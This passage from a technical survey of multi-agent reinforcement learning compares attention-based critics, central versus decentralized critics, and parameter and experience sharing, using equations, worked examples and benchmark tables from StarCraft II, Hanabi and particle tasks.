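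Sharing the encodings also keeps the critic's input small. Each of MADDPG's $N$ critics takes in the observations and actions of all $N$ agents. If each agent contributes 20 numbers, eight agents need 8 × 8 × 20 = 1,280 inputs and sixteen need 5,120. MAAC encodes each agent once and reuses the result, so it needs 160 inputs for eight agents and 320 for sixteen. Lowe and colleagues describe their critic's input as growing linearly because they count a single critic. MAAC still computes a score for every pair of agents, so the number of scores grows quadratically, but $x_i$ stays the same length as the team grows.

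### What the MAAC experiments found

Iqbal and Sha tested MAAC on three particle-environment tasks. In Cooperative Treasure Collection, six hunters pick up coloured treasure and take it to whichever of two "bank" agents has the same colour. The agents share rewards for collecting and depositing, but hunters are penalised individually for collisions. Rover-Tower has four rovers, which cannot see their surroundings, and four towers, which can see the rovers and their destinations. Each episode pairs rovers and towers at random, and a tower can send its rover one of five symbols at each step. Each pair is penalised according to the rover's distance from its destination. The third task, Cooperative Navigation, is Lowe and colleagues' landmark task.

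The comparison included DDPG with no information about other agents, versions of MADDPG and COMA rebuilt on SAC, and a version of MAAC with equal attention weights. All methods had about the same total number of parameters, and each ran six times.

| Method | Treasure Collection | Rover-Tower | Cooperative Navigation (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAC | Strong | Strong | −1.74 |
| MAAC with equal weights | Strong | Weak | −1.76 |
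| MADDPG with SAC | Weak | Strong | −2.09 |
| COMA with SAC | Weak | Weak | −1.89 |
| DDPG | Fairly strong | Very weak | Not reported |

Learned attention weights made a clear difference only in Rover-Tower, where a rover's reward depends on one particular tower and the pairing changes every episode. Iqbal and Sha suggest that in the other two tasks, an agent's own observation is enough to estimate its return reasonably well.

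Iqbal and Sha then varied the size of the team. In Treasure Collection, MAAC's advantage over MADDPG with SAC was 17% with four agents, 98% with eight and 208% with twelve. They credit this to the critic's ability to select relevant agents, but equal weights did about as well as learned ones with eight agents, so much of the advantage probably came from shared matrices and a fixed-length summary of the teammates. Rover-Tower gives better evidence for selection, because MAAC's average reward held steady as the team grew, while MADDPG's fell.

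In Rover-Tower, the critic's attention weights for a rover were concentrated on its paired tower, although the training data did not label the pairs. The weights shifted when the pairing changed, and those on other rovers were close to zero. The rovers' critics used different mixtures of the four heads, while in Treasure Collection all agents used them similarly. At execution the rover has no access to these weights and relies on its tower's symbols.

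### ATT-MADDPG: attention over teammates' possible actions

Attention in a critic need not run over agents. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG*, started from the fact that an action's value depends on how likely the teammates are to do each thing they might do:

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

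Suppose braking at a junction is worth 8 if the other car goes and 0 if it stops. If the other car goes 75% of the time, braking is worth 6 on average. If its policy changes so that it goes 25% of the time, braking is worth 2. Only the weights on the 8 and the 0 have changed. ATT-MADDPG builds this structure into MADDPG's critic, which computes $K$ estimates, each meant to cover a group of similar teammate actions, and combines them using attention weights. Four groups were enough even for continuous actions.

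Mao and colleagues interpret the weights as a model of the teammates' joint policy. But the critic calculates the weights from the actions the teammates actually took, so the weights may only select the estimate that fits those actions.

Whatever the weights represent, the attention mattered. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs.

| Method | Cooperative Navigation | Predator and prey |
|---|---|---|
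| ATT-MADDPG, $K = 4$ | −1.27 | 3.59 |
| MADDPG | −1.77 | 1.92 |
| $K$ estimates without attention | −2.83 | 1.90 |

They also trained routers to split internet traffic among several paths so that no link became overloaded. ATT-MADDPG beat MADDPG on a small network and by a wider margin on a larger one. After about a thousand training episodes, it also beat a standard rule for splitting traffic.

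### Attention critics in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems keep attention in the critic and let each agent act on its own information. *A-MADiff* (2026), which schedules AI content-generation jobs in mobile networks, uses attention because joining all observations treats every agent as equally important. Its critic outputs a value for each of an agent's possible actions, as MAAC's does. *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a graph-attention critic to MAPPO and a related algorithm.

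In *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actors and the critic share encoders and a network that processes the history. Deleting the critic after training removes only its separate value layers. The actors keep the shared layers, so training the critic can also affect what they extract from their own observations.

Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, uses the critic's attention weights to assign credit. In their example, agents A, B and C must carry a fridge together while D does nothing. The team earns 9 if all three lift, and each lifts half the time. The average value over all agents' choices is 9/8, so when the lift succeeds, MAPPO gives all four agents an advantage of about 7.9, including D. COMA correctly gives D an advantage of 0, but it gives each lifter only 4.5, because the value with the other two lifting is 4.5 on average. A baseline that averages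 over the actions of A, B and C together gives each of them about 7.9 and still gives D nothing. MACA groups agents when the attention weights between them exceed a threshold, then combines baselines of all three kinds. The table shows win rates on two StarCraft II battles.

| Method | 5 marines against 6 | 10 Protoss units against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.2% | 53.0% |
| MAPPO with an attention critic | 79.2% | 55.8% |
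| MACA | 87.0% | 75.8% |

Replacing MAPPO's critic with an attention network added only 3 to 4 points, and the second of these gains is much smaller than the variation between runs. Most of MACA's gain came from how it used the critic's output to assign credit.

Some designs also use attention in the actor, and what an agent needs at execution then depends on which agents its actor attends to. In *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) trained agents to contain epidemics on a network, with one agent per node. Their critic attends to the whole network, because an infection at one node can eventually reach distant ones. Each actor attends only to its own neighbourhood. The critic's computation grows with the square of the number of agents, but the critic is used only in training, which involved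 50 agents. The trained policy also worked on networks of different shapes and sizes, and it outperformed MAPPO. Execution is decentralized in that no agent needs information about the whole network, but an agent that cannot observe its neighbours' states directly would need messages from them.

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) presents TAAC, a method in which the actor attends to every teammate's observation. TAAC removes the direct path from an agent's own encoding to its action, so every decision must pass through the attention layer. An added loss discourages teammates from having nearly identical internal vectors. TAAC agents can in principle exceed the best return that decentralized policies can reach, but they need a working connection to the whole team at every step. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon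 and Kedziora recommend TAAC for settings such as digital games, where a short delay to gather everyone's observations is acceptable.

TAAC was tested in simulated football with three players per team, after each method had trained for seven days. In a league of 5,000 games, TAAC had the best win rate, and PPO, whose agents learn and act separately, came a close second. MAAC did much worse, but it had learned so slowly that it never reached the training stages against competent opponents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether attention in the actor is better than attention in the critic alone.

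## Does a central critic produce better agents?

MADDPG, COMA and MAAC are all based on the assumption that a critic with more information trains better actors. Lowe and colleagues argued that the extra information makes coordinated behaviour easier to learn, and later researchers expected central critics to speed up training or make it more stable. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that recent methods with a central critic had seldom been compared with a decentralized version.

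A decentralized critic estimates the team return from one agent's own history and action. Agents use neither a central nor a decentralized critic at execution, so the choice between them affects only how close training gets to $V_{own}$.

### The same update on average

Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the histories of all agents and $\mathbf{a}$ for their joint action. An exact central critic gives $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. An exact decentralized critic gives the average of that value over everything agent $i$ cannot see:

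$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]$$

With a central critic, the actor's expected update is the average of $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The gradient term depends only on the agent's own history and action, so it is the same in all situations that differ only in what the teammates saw and did. One can therefore average $Q$ over those situations first:

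$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i]\, \nabla \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected update with a decentralized critic. A decentralized critic averages over the teammates while it learns its values, whereas with a central critic the actor does this averaging over many updates. Lyu and colleagues conclude that, in theory, agents do not learn to cooperate any better with a central critic than with a decentralized one.

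They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C and receive a shared reward:

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. C is also the best choice for agent 2, so both agents drift towards C and a reward of 5. A central critic quickly learns that A with A is worth 11, but when agent 1 plays A, it receives that value only if agent 2 also plays A, and otherwise receives −30 or 0. Once agent 2 mostly plays C, agent 1 gains from switching to A only if agent 2 plays A more than 5 times in 16. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on C, while a single controller that chose both actions always learned to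 get the reward of 11.

### More noise around that average

Suppose an agent takes an action whose value depends on a teammate's choice between two equally likely actions. The joint value is 10 in one case and −6 in the other. An exact decentralized critic always gives 2. An exact central critic gives 10 half the time and −6 half the time, which also averages 2 but has a variance of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-6 - 2)^2 = 64$$

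If the gradient term $\nabla \log \pi_i$ is 0.5 for this action, the decentralized critic produces an update of 1 every time. The central critic produces 5 or −3, so half of its updates make a good action less likely. The average of 16 of these updates still has a typical error of 1, as large as the expected update.

In general, the central critic adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i \rVert^2\big]$$

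to the variance of the update. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if nothing hidden from the agent affects the value of its actions. In 200 trials of a simple two-agent game, Lyu and colleagues measured no variance from this source with decentralized critics and a positive amount with central ones.

Teammates' observations add noise just as their actions do. In another of Lyu and colleagues' games, two agents each see a random bit and must guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guesses are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Every guess is worth 0 on average, and an exact decentralized critic always gives that value. The central critic's values have a variance of 50, and none of that variation helps the actors, because they cannot see each other's bits.

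A teammate's mistake can lower the value that a central critic assigns to a good action, so one agent's poor behaviour can hold back the others' learning. Researchers call this centralized-decentralized mismatch. One remedy, used in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025), is to form the central critic by monotonically combining separate critics for each agent, much as QMIX does.

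### Why learned critics can behave differently

These results assume that each critic is exact for the current policies. Real critics have to learn their values, which gives a central critic an advantage. In the example, each pair of actions always gives the same return, either 10 or −6, so a central critic can learn each value from a few samples. A decentralized critic receives both returns for the same input and has to average many of them to arrive at 2.

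A decentralized critic also goes out of date sooner than a central one. If the teammate learns to choose the better action 90% of the time, the correct decentralized value rises to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, and a critic that still estimates 2 misleads the actor until its estimate is corrected. The central critic's values of 10 and −6 remain correct, though in longer tasks they would change too.

Lyu and colleagues describe the choice between a central and a decentralized critic as a trade of bias against variance. A learned decentralized critic tends to have more bias, meaning errors that do not average out, while a central critic produces noisier updates. They expect a central critic's problems to grow with the size of the team, because its input and the number of possible joint actions both grow.

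Many algorithms also differ from the theory by not using the critic's action values to update the actor. Instead, they subtract the critic's estimate, as a baseline, from the return that the team actually received. The proof that central critics add variance does not cover this use of a critic. The sampled return contains noise from the teammates whichever critic is used, and a central critic can remove some of it. Suppose the agent in the example has a second, equally likely action that returns 8 or −8 in the same two cases, and the teammate's choice follows from an observation that only the central critic receives. The decentralized baseline is 1, so the first action's advantage is 9 or −7, with a variance of 64. The central baseline is 9 in one case and −7 in the other, so the advantage is 1 in both and the variance is zero.

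### Critics that see only the state

Many central critics, including one version of COMA's, take the state as input instead of the agents' histories. A state is usually more compact than a set of histories, so its value is easier to learn. But *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that a state-only critic can bias the actors' updates even if its values are exact.

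The state does not include what the agents have learned about it, so its value is an average over all the histories that can lead to it, whether the agents know a great deal or almost nothing. The proof compares two joint histories that give the same probability distribution over states but lead the agents to act differently afterwards. The two histories generally have different values, but averaging the state values gives the same number for both, so that number must be wrong for at least one of them.

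Dec-Tiger, the game with two doors, shows how large the error can be. In Lyu and colleagues' version, listening costs the team 2. The agents earn 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose each agent listens twice and then opens the door it thinks is safer. The exact state value of listening is −18.175 wherever the tiger is, because the two states are mirror images. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they are 99.9% likely to be right. Listening once more costs 2, and opening the right-hand door then earns 19.93 on average, so the true value of listening is about 18. Any average of the two state values is still −18.175, whatever the agents have heard.

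A critic can use the state without this bias if it also takes in the agents' histories. The agents' actions depend on their histories and not directly on the state, so averaging such a critic's values over the possible states gives the correct history value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \mid \mathbf{h}\big] = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

A history-state critic therefore gives the same expected update as either kind of history critic. The variance is at least as high as with a central history critic, because the state can also vary while the actor's history stays the same. In the coin game, for example, a history-state critic values the answer "heads" at 1 or 0, depending on the coin, while a history critic always gives 0.5. Lyu and colleagues still recommend history-state critics for unfamiliar tasks, because these critics are unbiased in theory and often easier to learn.

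### Experiments with plain actor-critic methods

Lyu and colleagues compared central and decentralized history critics on small games and common benchmarks, usually with 20 runs per method. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, including predator-and-prey, box-pushing and StarCraft II. Where they differed, the decentralized critics did better.

On Dec-Tiger, agents with a central critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, which earns −15 on average but avoids the −100 for opening different doors. Agents with decentralized critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy updates, since both agents must open the same door at the same time to earn 20, and this is hard while their policies keep shifting. In Cleaner, a maze where agents earn rewards for visiting new squares, the best plan is to split up, but agents with a central critic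 both took the longer path. On three navigation tasks, some runs with a central critic failed to reach the best solution. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, agents with a central critic fell behind those with decentralized critics as the grid grew to 12 × 12.

The problem from the Climb Game also appeared in longer tasks. In Move Box, two agents can push a heavy box to a nearby spot for a reward of 10 or to a distant one for 100. Agents with either kind of history critic settled for the nearby spot, while agents with a state-only critic learned to reach the distant one. Lyu and colleagues think bias happened to push these agents out of a poor solution. In a recycling task that rewards agents for handling large items together, agents failed to cooperate whichever critic they trained with.

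Lyu and colleagues found that state-only critics combined with COMA did best in most of the StarCraft II battles. They explain that units outside a marine's view rarely affect what it should do, so the state value is close to the history value. The history-state critic matched the others on most tasks and clearly beat them on a predator-and-prey task, especially late in training.

### Independent and centralized PPO

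The most informative comparison on standard benchmarks uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much one update can change a policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and $A$ the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

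where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the update gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier than before. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that uses only the agent's own information, and MAPPO gives the critic global information. In both, the critic serves as a baseline for sampled returns.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO, with little tuning, matched or outperformed leading methods that learn a joint value. They suggest that IPPO is robust to some forms of non-stationarity. Clipping may contribute, since it keeps teammates' policies from changing abruptly.

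Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, compared IPPO and MAPPO. The two methods' median win rates over six runs were within 4 points of each other in 22 of 23 StarCraft II battles. The researchers also compared them on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and the highest possible score is 25. The table shows the average Hanabi scores, each from at least three runs, and the results of two of the battles.

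| Task | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 (win rate) | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| 27 marines against 30 (win rate) | 93.8% | 69.5% |
| Hanabi, 2 players (score) | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| Hanabi, 3 players (score) | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| Hanabi, 4 players (score) | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| Hanabi, 5 players (score) | 23.04 | 20.75 |

The central critic made no difference in two-player Hanabi but added 2.3 points with five players, whereas Lyu and colleagues expected central critics to become less effective as teams grow. One possible reason for the gain is that the cards a player cannot see explain much of the variation in the final score, so a critic given those cards provides a better baseline. Players in both versions have the same information when they act, so the gain comes entirely from training.

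MAPPO ended slightly ahead of IPPO on two particle tasks that involve communication. The Google Research Football drills can't be used to compare the two methods, because each agent's observation already contains the full state.

The critic's input also matters. Yu and colleagues tested two MAPPO critics, one that received global information plus the agent's own observation, and one that received the same input without the duplicated entries. In a battle of eight Protoss units against nine, the version with duplicates won 63.3% of games, the trimmed version 84.4% and IPPO 82.8%, although results varied widely between runs. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* notes that MAPPO and IPPO typically perform similarly, and that a critic with hand-picked relevant features can outperform both.

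### Robots, lookup tables and unfamiliar teammates

Studies from 2025 and 2026 make these comparisons outside the usual benchmarks. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots to pull a load on cables around obstacles, with each robot acting on its own observations (*Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL*). In a simulated test with two robots, they trained MAPPO with and without giving the critic all robots' observations and hidden quantities such as the load's weight, the friction and the cable length. This extra information made the critic's estimates more accurate and raised the average reward.

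Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the task cannot be solved as separate single-robot problems. The experiment does not establish this, because it added the teammates' observations and the hidden physical quantities together, and knowing the weight of the load could improve the critic even for a robot working alone. They also start a new critic each time they enlarge the team, which favours a critic that learns quickly.

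In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026), two predators chased two prey on a grid, and all agents learned by Q-learning with lookup tables instead of neural networks. Independent learners stored a value for each of their own five actions. Central learners shared one table per team covering all 25 joint actions, and each agent chose its action by averaging over what its partner might do. The table is not a critic for a separate actor, but the experiment still bears on whether joint values help agents that choose their actions separately.

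Central learning made both predators and prey worse. After 200,000 training episodes, independent learners did significantly better in 22 of 24 comparisons on a 5 × 5 grid and in all 24 on an 8 × 8 grid. Part of the gap came from learning on the team's summed reward, which makes credit assignment harder. When both teams used the same method on the 5 × 5 grid and all agents were equally fast, the summed reward lengthened the hunt by 3.3 steps and the joint table added another 4.3.

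When the predators stopped averaging and both followed the best joint action in their table, joint values helped in one setting. On the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, capture time fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7. Joint values did not help in any setting on the larger grid. In 80% to 94% of state visits there, the predators had never tried the joint action their table rated best, so following the table mostly meant trying something new. A single predator could also catch prey alone, so the task never required teamwork.

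Atif and Atif also found that the way the code broke ties between actions could change which method looked better. When both teams used the same method on the larger grid, central learning looked worse in five of six settings if independent learners broke ties by taking the first action in the list, but better in five of six if both methods broke ties at random.

*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which the learning agents must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates whose policies are fixed. Earlier methods gave the critic only the learning agents' histories. McAlinden and colleagues also gave it the unfamiliar teammates' histories during training, but the actors still did not use them. The paper proves that both kinds of critic give unbiased advantage estimates if their values are accurate.

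An example with two learning agents and four unfamiliar ones illustrates the effect on noise. The agents earn 1 if all six choose the same number and 0 otherwise. In half the episodes, each unfamiliar agent chooses 0 with probability 0.9. In the other half, each chooses 1 with probability 0.75. The learning pair plays 0 in 80% of rounds and 1 in the rest. When the pair plays 0, the variance of its estimated advantage is 0.221 with the narrower critic and 0.124 with the critic that includes all histories. The variance is lower because a baseline that reflects which kind of teammates are present removes the variation due to the kind of teammate.

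Whether the better-informed baseline reduces variance depends on the policy. If the pair plays 0 only 20% of the time, it raises the variance for that action from 0.221 to about 0.265, because the baseline then mostly reflects how well playing 1 would have worked, which is a poor guide to playing 0. McAlinden and colleagues expect variance to fall on average, since the reduction is largest for the actions an agent chooses most often, but they do not prove that lower variance leads to faster learning.

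The experiments tested two learning algorithms, POAM and MAT, and critics with all histories matched or beat the narrower ones. In Stag Hunt, where catching a stag takes at least two agents, MAT agents trained with the all-histories critic got higher returns with all four kinds of unfamiliar teammates, and three of the differences were statistically significant. In a StarCraft II battle of eight marines against nine, the all-histories critic raised POAM's return by 0.54 to 1.00 with five kinds of teammates (all p-values below 0.01), but the differences for MAT were not significant.

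### When a central critic is worth using

A central critic has helped most where hidden information strongly affects the return and the critic serves as a baseline for sampled returns, as in five-player Hanabi and the games with unfamiliar teammates. It can add little in most StarCraft II battles, because an agent's own observation already predicts the outcome fairly well.

Most of the unfavourable results come from tasks, such as Dec-Tiger, in which the critic's values weight the updates directly and small changes in one agent's policy spoil the other's plan. Large joint spaces can also be a problem, because a critic cannot learn accurate values for combinations that the agents have hardly tried. But the comparison between 2-player and 5-player Hanabi shows that team size alone does not determine whether a central critic helps.

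Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralized critics where central training is impossible or cumbersome, for example when no simulator is available.

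## Do agents learn faster by sharing experience or network weights?

A central critic judges one agent's actions using what every agent saw. Teammates can also help each other learn by sharing their experience or by training a single network together. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared both options with sending observations, at a time when agents stored their values in lookup tables.

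### Hunters and prey

Tan's hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter sees only the closest prey within a limited range. It gets a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. A hunter that can see two cells in each direction has 26 situations to learn about, because the prey can be in 25 relative positions or out of sight. Each trial ends with the first capture, and the score is the number of steps taken. Tan measured this score during training, when hunters still tried random moves, and again in a test after learning had settled.

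In the first experiment the hunters shared what they saw. A scout that could not catch prey reported its sightings to a single hunter, which then needed fewer steps both in training and in the test. Next, two hunters scouted for each other, and the result depended on how far they could see:

| Range of sight | Sharing sightings, in training | Sharing sightings, in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Worse than independent hunters | Same |
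| Medium | Same | Better |
| Long | Better | Better |

Hunters that could see only a short distance lost track of the prey before their partners could learn to follow the reports. When sharing helped in the test, the hunters were still exchanging sightings, so their policies included communication.

In the second experiment, the hunters shared only what they had learned. Two hunters, each able to catch prey alone, either updated one common table, averaged their separate tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps, or exchanged episodes. When exchanging episodes, a hunter that caught a prey sent its partner the whole sequence of sensations, actions and rewards, and the partner replayed it to update its own table. All three methods sped up training without changing the final performance, which is consistent with the ceiling on decentralized policies. Tan found that none was clearly better than the others.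 Hunters learned fastest from the episodes of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. Hunters with different ranges of sight can also exchange episodes, while a common table requires identical hunters.

In the last experiment, a capture required two hunters on or next to the prey. Independent hunters often chased different prey. Hunters that could see each other eventually needed fewer steps, and hunters that also exchanged sightings needed fewer still. But both kinds learned more slowly at first than independent hunters, since adding the partner's position can raise the number of situations from 26 to 26 × 26 = 676.

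### One network for the whole team

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights, is the deep-learning version of the common table. The usual reference is *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer trained cooperative policies without explicit communication, including on tasks with hundreds of agents.

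Parameter sharing speeds up learning mainly by giving the network more data. If eight agents act for 100 steps, one shared network gets 800 transitions (a transition is one agent's observation, action, reward and next observation at one step), while eight separate networks get 100 each. Sharing also leaves fewer weights to update.

Sharing weights can also take away good policies. Suppose two agents with identical histories must choose different doors. A shared network gives both the same probability $p$ of going left, so they succeed with probability

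$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

Separate networks could succeed every time. The usual remedy is to add a label, such as the agent's number, to the shared network's input. The shared network then computes $\pi(a \mid h, i)$, which can in principle represent any set of separate policies.

It may not learn them, however. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) compared separate networks, one shared network with and without a label, and a new method, SePS, which trains one network per group of similar agents. The table shows the highest return each team reached, summed over its agents. Higher is better, so −180 is better than −612.

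| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with labels | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, 15 agents of 3 types | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Coloured landmarks, 30 agents of 5 types with different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft II, 10 units of 3 types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

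In the landmark tasks, each agent must go to the landmark of its own colour but cannot see its own colour. The colours stay the same from episode to episode, so an agent with its own network can learn its destination from the reward alone. Agents that share a network without labels can't tell which colour they are, so they settle on a compromise position between the landmarks.

The result for separate networks is reversed in the warehouse. Each robot earns a reward only for delivering a shelf of the right colour, and a robot learning alone almost never makes such a delivery by chance. When robots share weights, the others can learn from one robot's lucky delivery. In the StarCraft II battle, where all units receive the same reward, even one network without labels beat separate networks by a wide margin. Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing weights helps with credit assignment,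 and that this battle rewards similar behaviour, such as attacking the same enemy.

Labels worked poorly when the agents had many different jobs to learn. In a landmark task with ten agents, performance dropped sharply even with only three colours. To test whether the network was too small for several behaviours, Christianos and colleagues increased the number of weights in proportion to the number of colours. The larger networks failed too, and the researchers conclude that agents interfere with one another's learning. If one agent's data push a weight up while another's push it down, the updates partly cancel, or each undoes what the other has learned.

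SePS sorts the agents into groups before reinforcement learning begins. The agents first act at random. An encoder then turns each agent's number $i$ into a short vector $z$, and a decoder predicts the agent's next observation and reward from its current observation, its action and $z$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r, o' \mid o, a, z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid i)\, \|\, p(z)\big)$$

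The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the distance between the vectors' distribution and a fixed one. The decoder can identify the agent only from $z$, so agents that face the same rewards and dynamics get similar vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm can group them. The groups matched the real types in every task. Using too many groups did little harm, but using too few lowered returns. With 200 agents of four types, training a separate network for each agent took too much computation, while SePS needed only four networks. SePS can't help when identical agents should take on different roles, because nothing in the data from random play distinguishes them.

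Later results are less favourable to both labels and grouping. In *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), labels improved on plain sharing in StarCraft II battles with five or eight marines. They did not help with 27 marines or in the mixed-unit battle from the table, and they slowed training there. SePS beat plain sharing only in the five-marine battle. This conflicts with the 179 against 129 above and suggests that the benefit of grouping depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. The paper's pruning method, which gives agents different parts of one network, did best in all of these battles. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) also assigns each type of agent its own region of a shared network, and reports better performance than other ways of sharing.

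### Learning from a teammate's data

Agents can keep separate networks and still learn from all the team's data. In shared experience actor-critic (SEAC), introduced by Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent has its own actor $\pi_i$ and critic $V_i$, which take in only that agent's kind of observation. The actor's loss is

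$$L_i = -\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, \delta_i - \lambda \sum_{k \ne i} \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)} \log \pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)\, \delta_k$$

where $\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_i(o_k') - V_i(o_k)$. The first term is ordinary actor-critic learning on the agent's own data. The sum adds every teammate's data, with agent $i$'s critic judging how well teammate $k$'s action turned out. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the teammates' data count. Christianos and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, and $\lambda = 0$ gives independent learning.

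The fraction is an importance weight. It is needed because the teammate chose its actions with its own probabilities. Suppose teammate $k$ goes left 80% of the time and agent $i$ would do so 40% of the time. The weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 when the teammate goes left and 0.6/0.2 = 3 when it goes right. If $f$ is the rest of the expression for an action, the average over the teammate's choices is

$$0.8 \times 0.5\, f(\text{left}) + 0.2 \times 3\, f(\text{right}) = 0.4\, f(\text{left}) + 0.6\, f(\text{right})$$

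This is what agent $i$ would have got by choosing for itself. The weight corrects only for the choice of action, and not for the fact that the teammate may reach situations that agent $i$ seldom sees. The critic's loss adds the teammates' squared prediction errors with the same weights:

$$\big(V_i(o_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \ne i} \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)} \big(V_i(o_k) - y_k\big)^2, \qquad y_k = r_k + \gamma V_i(o_k')$$

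SEAC assumes that all agents have the same possible observations and actions, but their rewards may differ. Christianos and colleagues tested it on tasks where rewards are rare. The table gives average final returns over five runs.

| Task | Independent learning | One shared policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators, one prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, three agents on a 15 × 15 grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
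| Foraging, two agents that must cooperate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Warehouse, four robots on a 10 × 11 grid | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Warehouse, four robots on a 10 × 20 grid | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

With $N$ robots in the warehouse, SEAC's scores began to rise after about $1/N$ of the steps that independent learners needed. Sharing experience added less than 4% to the computing time. In a StarCraft II battle with a reward only at the end, the marines did not learn to win with any method, and those trained with SEAC learned to run away.

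More data can't fully explain SEAC's advantage, because the shared policy trained on the same data and levelled off lower than SEAC. Christianos and colleagues attribute this to the shared policy's agents behaving identically. SEAC's agents start from different random weights and can specialize. Most importance weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, a sign that the agents' policies were similar but not the same. The comparison doesn't show that SEAC beats a shared network with labels, which did far better than an unlabelled one in the coloured warehouse.

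Sharing data also kept the agents learning at similar speeds. When robots learn independently, one often gets ahead and delivers most of the requested shelves, which leaves the others little to learn from. In the predator task, a predator that has learned to approach the prey still earns no reward if its partners are wandering.

MADDPG matched SEAC in the predator task (2.04), and QMIX did about as well as SEAC in the cooperative foraging task (0.79, with large variation between runs), but neither learned anything in the warehouse. QMIX requires a shared reward, so Christianos and colleagues trained it on the sum of the agents' rewards. This may have made learning harder, though independent learners still learned the easiest warehouse task with the summed reward.

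### Sharing only the surprising transitions

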